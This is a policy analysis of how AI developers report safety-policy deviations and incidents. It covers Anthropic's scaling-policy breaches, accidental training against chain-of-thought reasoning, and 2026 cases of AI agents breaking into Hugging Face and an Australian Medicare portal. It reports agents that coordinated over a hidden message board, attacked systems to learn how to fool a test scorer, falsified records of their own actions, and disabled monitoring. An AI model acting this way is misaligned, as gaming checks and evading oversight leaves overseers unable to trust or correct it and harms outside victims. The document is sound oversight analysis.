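Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients who include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breaches it confirms, document the findings and protect the person who reported. In February 2026 it also gave employees an informal way to ask whether something might be a violation, according to its policy page, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

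Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on all such reports, whether or not the company has substantiated them. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public. An outside reviewer also checks about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures.

A separate clause comes closer to a public reporting duty. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later Risk Report. Up to six months can pass between Risk Reports, and each describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A deviation that begins just after that date could go unreported for about seven months, compared with limits of 60 days for a nuclear operator and 45 for a vaccine maker. The eleven-month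 gap in bioweapons filtering, which Constantin reported, became public through a Risk Report.

Anthropic's most explicit list of breaches dates from October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. Anthropic found four shortfalls:

| Shortfall | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval had ended | Clarified the interval and extended it to six months |
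| It replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading required | Removed the ambiguity |
| Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities | Began tracking such gaps systematically |
| Evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin in the policy | Noted in the new policy that current techniques can't give confident predictions of this kind |

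Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It volunteered a specific list, including the embarrassing third item. A nuclear operator would probably not have had to report a departure like the first, since Anthropic did complete the tests. But in three of the four cases, Anthropic responded at least partly by changing the text of the policy. The list also includes little information about which decisions had relied on the weaker evaluations, so readers have to take the judgement of minimal risk on trust.

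### Models trained against their written reasoning

A model can learn to hide its intentions from monitors if training rewards written reasoning that looks good. Training can do this by accident if the reward function, the program that scores the model's work, receives the reasoning as input. Developers who want to monitor the reasoning therefore try to withhold it from that program.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases in which Anthropic did not manage this:

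- In the training of Claude Opus 4, the scoring program saw the reasoning, apparently because the company had not settled whether it wanted to avoid this.
- A technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.
- Another error exposed it in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

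These cases probably did not breach Anthropic's framework, which has commitments on evaluations, safeguards and reports but no rule against scoring a model's reasoning. The two technical errors look like departures from an internal practice, since Anthropic described them as errors. The Opus 4 case may have been neither a breach nor a departure, because Anthropic had not decided on the practice at the time. If a Risk Report had described hidden reasoning as one of the company's safeguards, the clause on deviations would have applied, and Anthropic would have had to account for the deviation in a later report.

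In a strictly legal system, then, the most informative of these events might never reach a regulator. A record of the largest one, with the open items marked, could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Internal practice: hide the model's reasoning from the scoring program. No matching rule in the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Conduct | An error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also affected. No sign that anyone approved it |
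| Dates | Began by the training of the 4.6 models; disclosed on 7 April 2026. Dates of discovery and repair: to come from the training records |
| Reliance | To recheck: the February sabotage assessment of Opus 4.6, the decision to use Mythos Preview internally, and any monitoring that reads these models' reasoning |
| Cause | A technical error in part of the training tasks. Why no check caught it: open |
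| Correction | Repair the tasks, test new ones before use, and give these models' reasoning less weight as evidence |
| Similar cases | The smaller error in Opus 4.6 and the unclear policy for Opus 4. To check: later models that learned from the affected ones |

The reliance entry might be reassuring. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's case for safety did not depend much on readable reasoning, and that the company tries harder to get the central parts of its safety plan right. Redwood also praises Anthropic for disclosing the errors. It is mainly concerned that such a mistake with later models could invalidate tests that the company does depend on.

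Redwood Research can only speculate about the cause. It suggests that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that a few hours of work would have exposed the larger error in the 4.6 models, for example by inspecting what the scoring program received in 100 random samples. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance that all 100 would be clean is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. The smaller error was much harder to find that way, as 100 samples would have caught it at most 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would have required about 30,000. An automated test that alters only the reasoning in a sample and checks whether the score changes would be better suited to the smaller error.

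Both technical errors affected Opus 4.6, but Anthropic noticed the small one first. Searching just 100 samples for similar cases at that point would almost certainly have revealed the large one too, possibly in time to protect part of Mythos Preview's training.

### Vague rules produce few deviations

A company's departure from its own safety rules can be identified only if the rules are clear. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. The frameworks often left companies discretion over the most important steps, such as pausing development, by using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that it is hard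 to tell whether companies have kept such commitments, and note that the legal meaning of a "violation" under SB 53 is also unclear.

The scores are low partly because the field is young, and they measure companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. A company with a vague framework may still take good precautions. But it will have few deviations to report, so counting deviation reports would make it look better than a company that made specific commitments and occasionally missed them.

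Even Anthropic's relatively detailed policy has this problem. Version 3.0 gave the company 30 days to publish a discussion of an internal model's risks after "determining" that the model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, but it did not say when the company had to make that determination. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published its analysis on 7 April. It missed the deadline by nearly two weeks if it made the determination on the first day, but was on time if it made the determination after 8 March.

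The online post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* finds it unclear whether Anthropic broke this clause. It considers a breach of a second requirement more likely. This required a discussion when Anthropic "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model, and some partner companies had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. A commenter replied that a deployment is public only if ordinary members of the public can get access. The policy did not define "publicly", so both readings are possible.

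On 2 April, five days before publishing the analysis, Anthropic changed the point of comparison in the 30-day clause from its public models to models covered by an earlier Risk Report. In its notice of the update, the company highlighted two other clarifications and otherwise mentioned only smaller edits for style and clarity. Version 3.4 still counts the 30 days from the company's own determination. Counting from the first day of internal use would let outsiders check the deadline using dates alone.

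### Changing the rule instead of reporting a breach

A developer that expects to miss a commitment can also amend it first. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections for more dangerous models, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it activated the standard for Claude Opus 4. The company called the revision minor, and it may have been a sensible correction. But without the amendment, Anthropic would have had a deviation to report if it had activated the standard while unable to stop such insiders.

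The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic had committed to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, those others set the pace and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

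In exchange, the company committed itself to regular Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic can use these to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. If the company justifies proceeding largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already pose, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The company can now approve and explain a decision that could have breached the old policy.

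thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change before acting on it, given that it was not going to keep the earlier promises. He still counts it as breaking promises that people had relied on, and expects it to make trust between companies and governments harder. Strictly, an amendment is not a violation, and a company should be free to drop a rule that has stopped making sense. But the February rewrite affected safety far more than the four shortfalls of 2024 put together, so a system that collected only breaches would have recorded the three-day delay and missed the rewrite.

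California and New York partly address this problem by requiring developers to publish and justify material changes to their safety rules within 30 days. This prevents developers from weakening their rules without saying so, which Stelling and colleagues found hard to distinguish from legitimate adaptation when companies gave no change logs or reasons. Anthropic's policy sets a stricter deadline, since the company promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

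The legal duty has several gaps. The developer decides for itself whether a change is material. It must give a reason, but nobody has to accept it. Most importantly for deviation reports, the developer does not have to say whether it had already broken the old rule.

Nuclear regulators can be lenient about amended rules because an operator needs the Commission's approval to change its technical specifications. AI developers write and amend their own frameworks, so the same leniency would let them avoid reporting a breach by changing the rule before anyone looked for the breach. Requiring government approval for every amendment would be slow and might encourage companies to promise less. A lighter remedy would be to require companies to state, in every justification for an amendment, whether they complied with the old rule over the past year, whether they could comply with it on the day of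 the change, and what the new rule allows that the old one did not. New York's regulator could probably require this under its power to set further reporting requirements.

The hypothetical developer could then still extend its rule's deadline from a day to a week on 20 April. But by 20 May, it would have to disclose that earlier in April it had missed the old deadline by four days.

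## How quickly developers reported the incidents of 2026

Several developers' models broke into outside computer systems in 2026, so actual reporting delays can be compared with the legal deadlines. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered outside systems during tests. None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone.

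### Six cases and their dates

| Case | Model got in | Developer found out | Developer gave notice | Public learned | Who revealed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | The victim |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | The Australian government |
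| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | By about late September | Unknown |
| Meta: real-world systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 August | Apparently Meta |
| OpenAI: New South Wales government | About late September | Unknown | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | Unknown |

The evidence is much better for the first two cases than for the others. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack includes a detailed chronology. For the Medicare breach, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, and the dates in the table are in Australian time.

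Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The date of the Google case comes from *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the small Ukrainian news site bzh.life. The article calls it the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's began a month earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports only one thing about Meta, that the company said its models had hacked real systems during testing before release.

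OpenAI has since disclosed more cases. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* mentions six that the company revealed the week before the Medicare news. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* adds that agents "interacted in unexpected ways" with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, which does not necessarily mean they broke in.

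The Medicare delay was 83 days when both dates are given in the same time zone. News reports often give it as 84 days, including the headline of Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). That count runs from 18 June, the date of the access in American time, to 10 September, the date of the email in Australian time.

### Slow detection and slow reporting

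| Case | Break-in to discovery | Discovery to notice | Break-in to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 97 days |
| Anthropic's earliest case | Unknown | Unknown | 91 to 120 days |

In the Medicare case, 54 of the 83 days between the break-in and OpenAI's email to Australia passed before OpenAI is known to have noticed anything. Under a law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery, the email would have been due by day 57. These figures treat 12 August as the day of discovery, but OpenAI's security team had already documented the incident by that date and may have noticed it earlier. If so, slow reporting accounts for more of the delay.

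OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reports. Checking has some value, because a vague or false alarm wastes the recipient's time. But Services Australia, which runs Medicare, did its own checks anyway and took five days to confirm the weakness in its portal. OpenAI could have warned the agency in August and continued investigating. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted this at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

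OpenAI's later disclosure targets would also have led to faster reporting. Information Age quotes an Australian official's email of 18 September, which cites news reports that OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August was 28 August, almost two weeks before OpenAI told even the agency. However, OpenAI itself decides which category an incident belongs to.

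The Australian government caused some of the 14-day delay between OpenAI's email and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement. OpenAI sent the email at 2:42 in the morning to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and staff first looked at it about 35 hours later. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September. In the meantime, an official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

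OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, then reported it quickly. According to Dubach, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI, still unaware of its agents' role, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It recognised its agents' involvement on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next. A shorter reporting deadline would therefore have made no difference. The slow detection gave the agents time to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July.

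OpenAI did receive warnings, but the people who saw them did not recognise what they meant. The technical report describes three:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents going online without permission.
- **27 June:** A security alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
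- **5 July:** Responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They took it offline and put new restrictions in place, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. With a shared incident log, the teams might have connected the three events before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. A reporting deadline counted from when a company discovers an incident gives the company little reason to make these connections sooner.

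The New South Wales case suggests that monitoring can shorten the first part of the delay. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to alert the state government to a hack within 48 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* does not make clear whether the 48 hours began with the break-in or with its discovery. This is also a single case, which OpenAI described while apologising for an earlier one.

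### A small and self-selected sample

Only the Hugging Face and Medicare cases have all four dates, and they are not independent, because OpenAI found the Medicare access during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic also searched its transcripts after that attack. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders, some of the other cases might still be unknown.

The known cases probably make detection look faster than it is, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found yet, whose delays are still growing. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. If it found a November 2025 incident in October 2026, detection alone would have taken about eleven months. The known cases may also exclude incidents that a company noticed quickly and settled privately with the victim, which would make detection look slower than it is.

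The real number of incidents is certainly larger. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more across all major AI companies. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly. These counts may include cases where an agent escaped a test without entering anyone else's systems.

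The record is also a poor basis for ranking companies. OpenAI appears most often, but its review covered billions of agent runs, and a company that searched less would find fewer incidents. The discovery dates, which determine when most legal deadlines begin, also come mainly from the developers.

### How the account of the Hugging Face attack changed

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public account on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system, which had reached internal datasets and several credentials. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible. It had already informed law enforcement.

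Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It said they had been trying to steal the solutions to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that the second model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, and that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. It first described the agents' message board publicly on 5 August, at a security conference.

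Two long reports followed on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report disclosed the missed warnings and put the extent of the intrusion at 41 production servers and four private code repositories. It also covered the damage inside OpenAI, where agents had been able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring, as Axios notes. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, acknowledged that one training run had reinforced similar cheating.

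The other report was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also corrected the account of their motive. The agents could already produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not check whether answers had been obtained by cheating.

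These corrections matter for any report with an early deadline. A report due 15 days after OpenAI recognised its agents' role would have been due on 4 August. If it had matched the company's public statements by then, it would have given the wrong motive and left out the message board, even though responders had disabled parts of it on 20 July. A regulator who believed the agents were stealing answers might have told developers to keep test solutions off the internet, whereas one who knew that hundreds of agents had worked together to deceive a scorer would more likely have asked how developers keep agents apart and protect their records. California does not require amendments, so it could have been left with the first version.

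METR's investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information, though METR says the report notes any redactions important to its conclusions. METR did not examine OpenAI's response, so it could not confirm when the company first understood what was happening. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the specific prompt it gave the agents.

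### Would the law have required a report?

The following analysis of the Hugging Face attack under the definitions is hypothetical, because New York's law was not yet in force and no authority is known to have published a decision on the case. It assumes that both models exceed the legal computing threshold and that the EU Code of Practice binds OpenAI.

| Clause | Facts of the case | Met? |
|---|---|---|
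| California and New York: access to weights, with death or bodily injury | No reported theft of weights and no known injury | No |
| California and New York: catastrophic risk that materialises | A cyberattack without human oversight, but no deaths and no sign of damage near $1 billion | No |
| California and New York: loss of control, with death or bodily injury | Clear loss of control, but no known injury | No |
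| California and New York: deception of the developer | Agents falsified some records of their own actions | Arguably |
| EU Act: death or serious harm to health | None known | No |
| EU Act: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face rebuilt the affected servers | Probably not |
| EU Act: infringement of fundamental rights obligations | Agents obtained limited private data | Depends on whether it included personal data |
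| EU Act: serious harm to property or the environment | Cost of the response unknown | Unclear |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | Agents took over systems at two companies | Probably |

In the central event, an AI company lost control of hundreds of agents, which then broke into another company. The event does not meet the injury requirement in the state laws, so it could qualify only under their three-part clause on deception.

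The first requirement is that the agents used deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. These probably meet the requirement, since the scoring program they were meant to fool belonged to OpenAI and its staff need accurate transcripts to supervise the agents. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to pass a test rather than escape supervision.

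The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, and OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. But the agents were not instructed to falsify their records, and OpenAI calls their actions unintended, so the exception for such evaluations probably does not apply. If it covered everything that happens during a hacking test, developers would never have to report deception in the tests where it may be most dangerous.

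Finally, the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot", which supports reporting it. But the falsified entries were minor, and the company could say that the alarming part was the hacking, which this clause does not cover. The clause probably applies, but a developer could reasonably defend a decision not to file.

The EU Code seems to require a report more clearly, because its deadline for cybersecurity breaches does not depend on injury. OpenAI could still dispute whether a breach alone counts as a serious incident, and whether the Code covers the internal prototype, which did most of the damage. The Code more clearly covers GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI sells it.

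If all three regimes had applied and the deadlines had started on 20 July, they would have fallen as follows:

| Regime | Hypothetical deadline |
|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU Code, five days for a cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
| California, 15 days | 4 August |

OpenAI's public statement of 21 July came before all three. But for the deception clause, the company could argue that the 15-day period started later, because the METR team that examined the transcripts did not arrive until 29 July. The 15 days would then end on 13 August at the earliest.

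The Medicare case fits the state definitions even less well. The agent got around a government website's restrictions, but there is no sign that it injured anyone or deceived OpenAI. California's time limit for reporting would probably never have started, so OpenAI's 29-day wait after finding the incident would not have broken the state's incident-reporting rules. If the House bill had been law and applied to this model, its seven-day deadline would have fallen on 19 August, 22 days before OpenAI's email.

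None of the four companies appears to have publicly confirmed filing a critical safety incident report with California about any of these cases. They may have filed without saying so, since the reports are confidential, or they may have decided that the cases did not meet the definition. According to the complaint, OpenAI gave the figure of more than 80 losses of control to the Attorney General's office, whereas incident reports go to Cal OES.

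## When developers report on their own conduct

A state can use a developer's incident report to seek penalties against the developer, and people harmed by the incident may be able to obtain the report for a lawsuit. But the developer writes the report and decides whether the event meets the legal definition of an incident, which facts to include and what to name as the cause.

A developer can make all these choices in its own favour without lying. After the hypothetical break-in at the Belgian hospital, it could truthfully write that a network error had let an agent reach an outside server with a weak password, or that the agent had gone looking for spare computing power, guessed a hospital's password and stopped a program that carried medication orders. A regulator who read only about the network error would probably ask whether the company had closed the connection. If the regulator or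 the patient's lawyer read about the guessed password, they would also ask why the agent was willing to break in.

### When disclosure pays

A simple model shows how strong the temptation to stay silent can be. Suppose an event would cost the company *D* if it became known, through lost customers, lawsuits and closer supervision. If the company conceals the event and somebody discovers it, the company pays *D* plus a penalty for concealment, *F*. The chance of discovery is *q*. Disclosure costs *D* for certain, while concealment costs *q*(*D* + *F*) on average. Disclosure is therefore cheaper only when:

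*q* > *D* / (*D* + *F*)

If *D* is $100 million and *F* is $1 million, *q* must exceed 100/101, or about 99%. A company that put the chance of discovery at 95% would expect to lose about $96 million by concealing the event and $100 million by disclosing it.

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The amount depends on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies when a large frontier developer fails to file a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or does not comply with its own safety framework. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even at $3 million, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 97%.

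The incentive to disclose a departure from the safety framework is weaker still. Neither state requires developers to report one, so silence alone carries no penalty and *F* is zero. That makes the threshold 100%, so in the model a developer never gains by disclosing. Disclosure would also give the state evidence of a breach that could cost the developer up to $1 million.

Some of the things the model leaves out favour disclosure. Most importantly, the state reports are confidential, so filing one does not make the incident public. Suppose a confidential report costs the company *R* in staff time and official questions, and does not affect the chance that the public will find out. The company then expects to lose *qD* to publicity whether it reports or not, so reporting pays when *R* is less than *qF*. With a 50% chance of discovery and a $1 million penalty, it would report if *R* were below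 $500,000. The fine is therefore a stronger incentive than the 99% figure suggests, provided the company trusts the state to keep the report confidential and not to sue over its contents.

Concealment can also cost far more than the penalty in a reporting law. Uber hid a 2016 theft of data on 57 million people and paid the hackers $100,000. It later paid $148 million to settle with the American states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. If the whole settlement counted as the penalty for concealment, a 40% chance of discovery would be enough to make disclosure cheaper on average for a company facing the same $100 million cost of disclosure. This overstates the penalty for concealment, because the settlement also covered the breach itself.

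The model also omits factors that make silence more attractive. If lawyers think there is only an even chance that a court would call the event reportable, the expected penalty halves. The model also assumes that the company already knows about the event. A penalty for hiding known incidents can discourage a company from searching its agents' records for unknown ones, because it can't conceal what it hasn't found. Finally, managers make the decision, and they may care more about their own jobs, or about the patient in the hospital, than about the company's expected losses.

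### Leniency, penalties and detection

The table shows how changes in policy affect the original model, in which disclosure makes the event public.

| Policy | Cost of disclosure | Cost if discovered after concealment | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million penalty | $100 million | $101 million | 99% |
| $100 million penalty | $100 million | $200 million | 50% |
| $1 million penalty, with $30 million of leniency | $70 million | $101 million | 69% |
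| $100 million penalty, with $30 million of leniency | $70 million | $200 million | 35% |

Leniency works by making disclosure cheaper, but a government can waive only the costs it controls, such as fines, and not the loss of customers. In the example, the government can offer $30 million of leniency only if official penalties for the event itself make up at least that much of *D*.

To break up cartels, American antitrust authorities offer immunity to the first member that confesses. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) estimated that this policy reduced cartel formation by 59% and raised detection by 62%. But cartel members confess partly because they fear another will confess first. An AI developer usually has no accomplice who might do so, though a victim, a cloud provider or an employee might reveal an incident.

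In theory, a large enough penalty would work at any chance of discovery. But if that chance is only 10%, the penalty has to be nine times the cost of disclosure, or $900 million in the example. Courts would hesitate to impose that much for a missing report, and the threat of it would give companies another reason not to look for problems.

Better detection raises *q* without changing the threshold. It works best for incidents that leave traces outside the company. Hugging Face, for example, could see that somebody had entered its systems. For purely internal events, such as staff skipping a safety test, detection depends on employees, auditors and access to the company's records.

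### Privilege and self-incrimination

After a serious incident, a company will want legal advice before it files anything. American attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain that advice, including what employees tell the company's lawyers. The separate work-product doctrine protects documents prepared for expected litigation, but neither protects the underlying facts. The hypothetical developer could refuse to hand over an engineer's interview with its lawyer, but not the log showing when the agent entered the hospital's server. Privilege also would not excuse the developer from filing a required report.

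Companies therefore have a reason to put lawyers in charge of technical investigations. After a 2019 data breach, Capital One had its law firm direct the security company Mandiant, which wrote a report on the cause. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the people suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant and had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators.

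For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on breaches. They found that lawyers responded to such rulings by restricting who could see investigators' findings, and often by telling investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports or to write no report at all. An AI developer that followed this advice would protect itself in court but keep the cause of an accident from the engineers who could prevent the next one. It would do better to run an ordinary engineering investigation, assuming that outsiders may read the report, and to keep legal advice in separate documents.

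Companies must also preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. In American federal courts, a judge who finds that a party deliberately destroyed electronic records can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to that party. For an AI incident, the evidence includes the agent's instructions and actions, the monitoring alerts, staff messages and the exact version of the model. If the developer deletes that version, an investigator can't run the agent again to see whether it would behave the same way. The records also must be stored where the agent can't alter them, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries about their own actions.

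American companies cannot refuse to report by invoking the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, because the Supreme Court has long held that corporations don't have that right. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court also held that an employee who keeps company records can't withhold them on the grounds that they would incriminate the employee personally. An individual engineer could still refuse to answer questions if the answers might expose her to prosecution.

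European law gives companies slightly more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the European Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand documents and factual answers from a company but may not force it to admit an infringement. By analogy, a developer might have to tell the European AI Office when it switched off a safeguard, but not admit that doing so was illegal.

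### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI puts many of these problems before a court. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on 29 September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. OpenAI told CBS News on 1 October that it looked forward to providing information.

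Other states also sought information. Alabama had issued its own subpoena in August under its deceptive trade practices law (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *In the Matter of Alabama Attorney General’s Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation*, 2026). On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced a coalition of 15 states in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that 15 states have also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack.

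Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties whom the state may name later.

The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, endangered it by testing dangerous models without adequate monitoring, and broke its own internal policies. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that no court had ruled on these allegations.

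| Subject | California's allegation | OpenAI's position | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of control | OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | It has found no other incident as severe as Hugging Face | How many of the agents entered outside systems |
| Cooperation | OpenAI withheld details of the full range of incidents it knew about | It has not stonewalled, and briefed the office several times | What it refused to provide, and why |
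| Subpoenas | OpenAI supplied public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages | It has engaged constructively and will continue to | Whether it had legal grounds for the redactions |
| Foreseeability | OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, and ignored or missed warnings | Every major AI lab has found the same problem | Whether the precautions were unreasonable by the law's standard |

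OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state's office did not respond to these points in detail, but said that the scale of the problem was unclear because OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

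The 80 incidents in the complaint are losses of control, though Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" could suggest 80 comparable attacks. The number came from OpenAI, so the two sides mainly dispute the details of the incidents rather than whether they happened.

OpenAI may not have had to report any of the 80 as losses of control under SB 53, since none is known to have injured anyone. An accurate incident log could therefore contain more than 80 entries while the state's emergency office correctly received no reports. OpenAI may still have owed the Attorney General fuller answers, because a subpoena can require records that a reporting law does not cover.

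Consumer law could also cost a developer far more than the $1 million maximum in SB 53, or less if the state can prove only a few violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count misleading statements instead, and a company may make thousands of those. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. In the OpenAI case, the state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests its models.

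California drew on OpenAI's own disclosures to build the case, NPR reports, including one from early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A research report published a month later, which California also used, found that more capable models were harder to supervise. Another developer might respond by publishing less, but that would not necessarily keep such evidence from a prosecutor. Reuters notes that OpenAI and its competitors disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers had found them.

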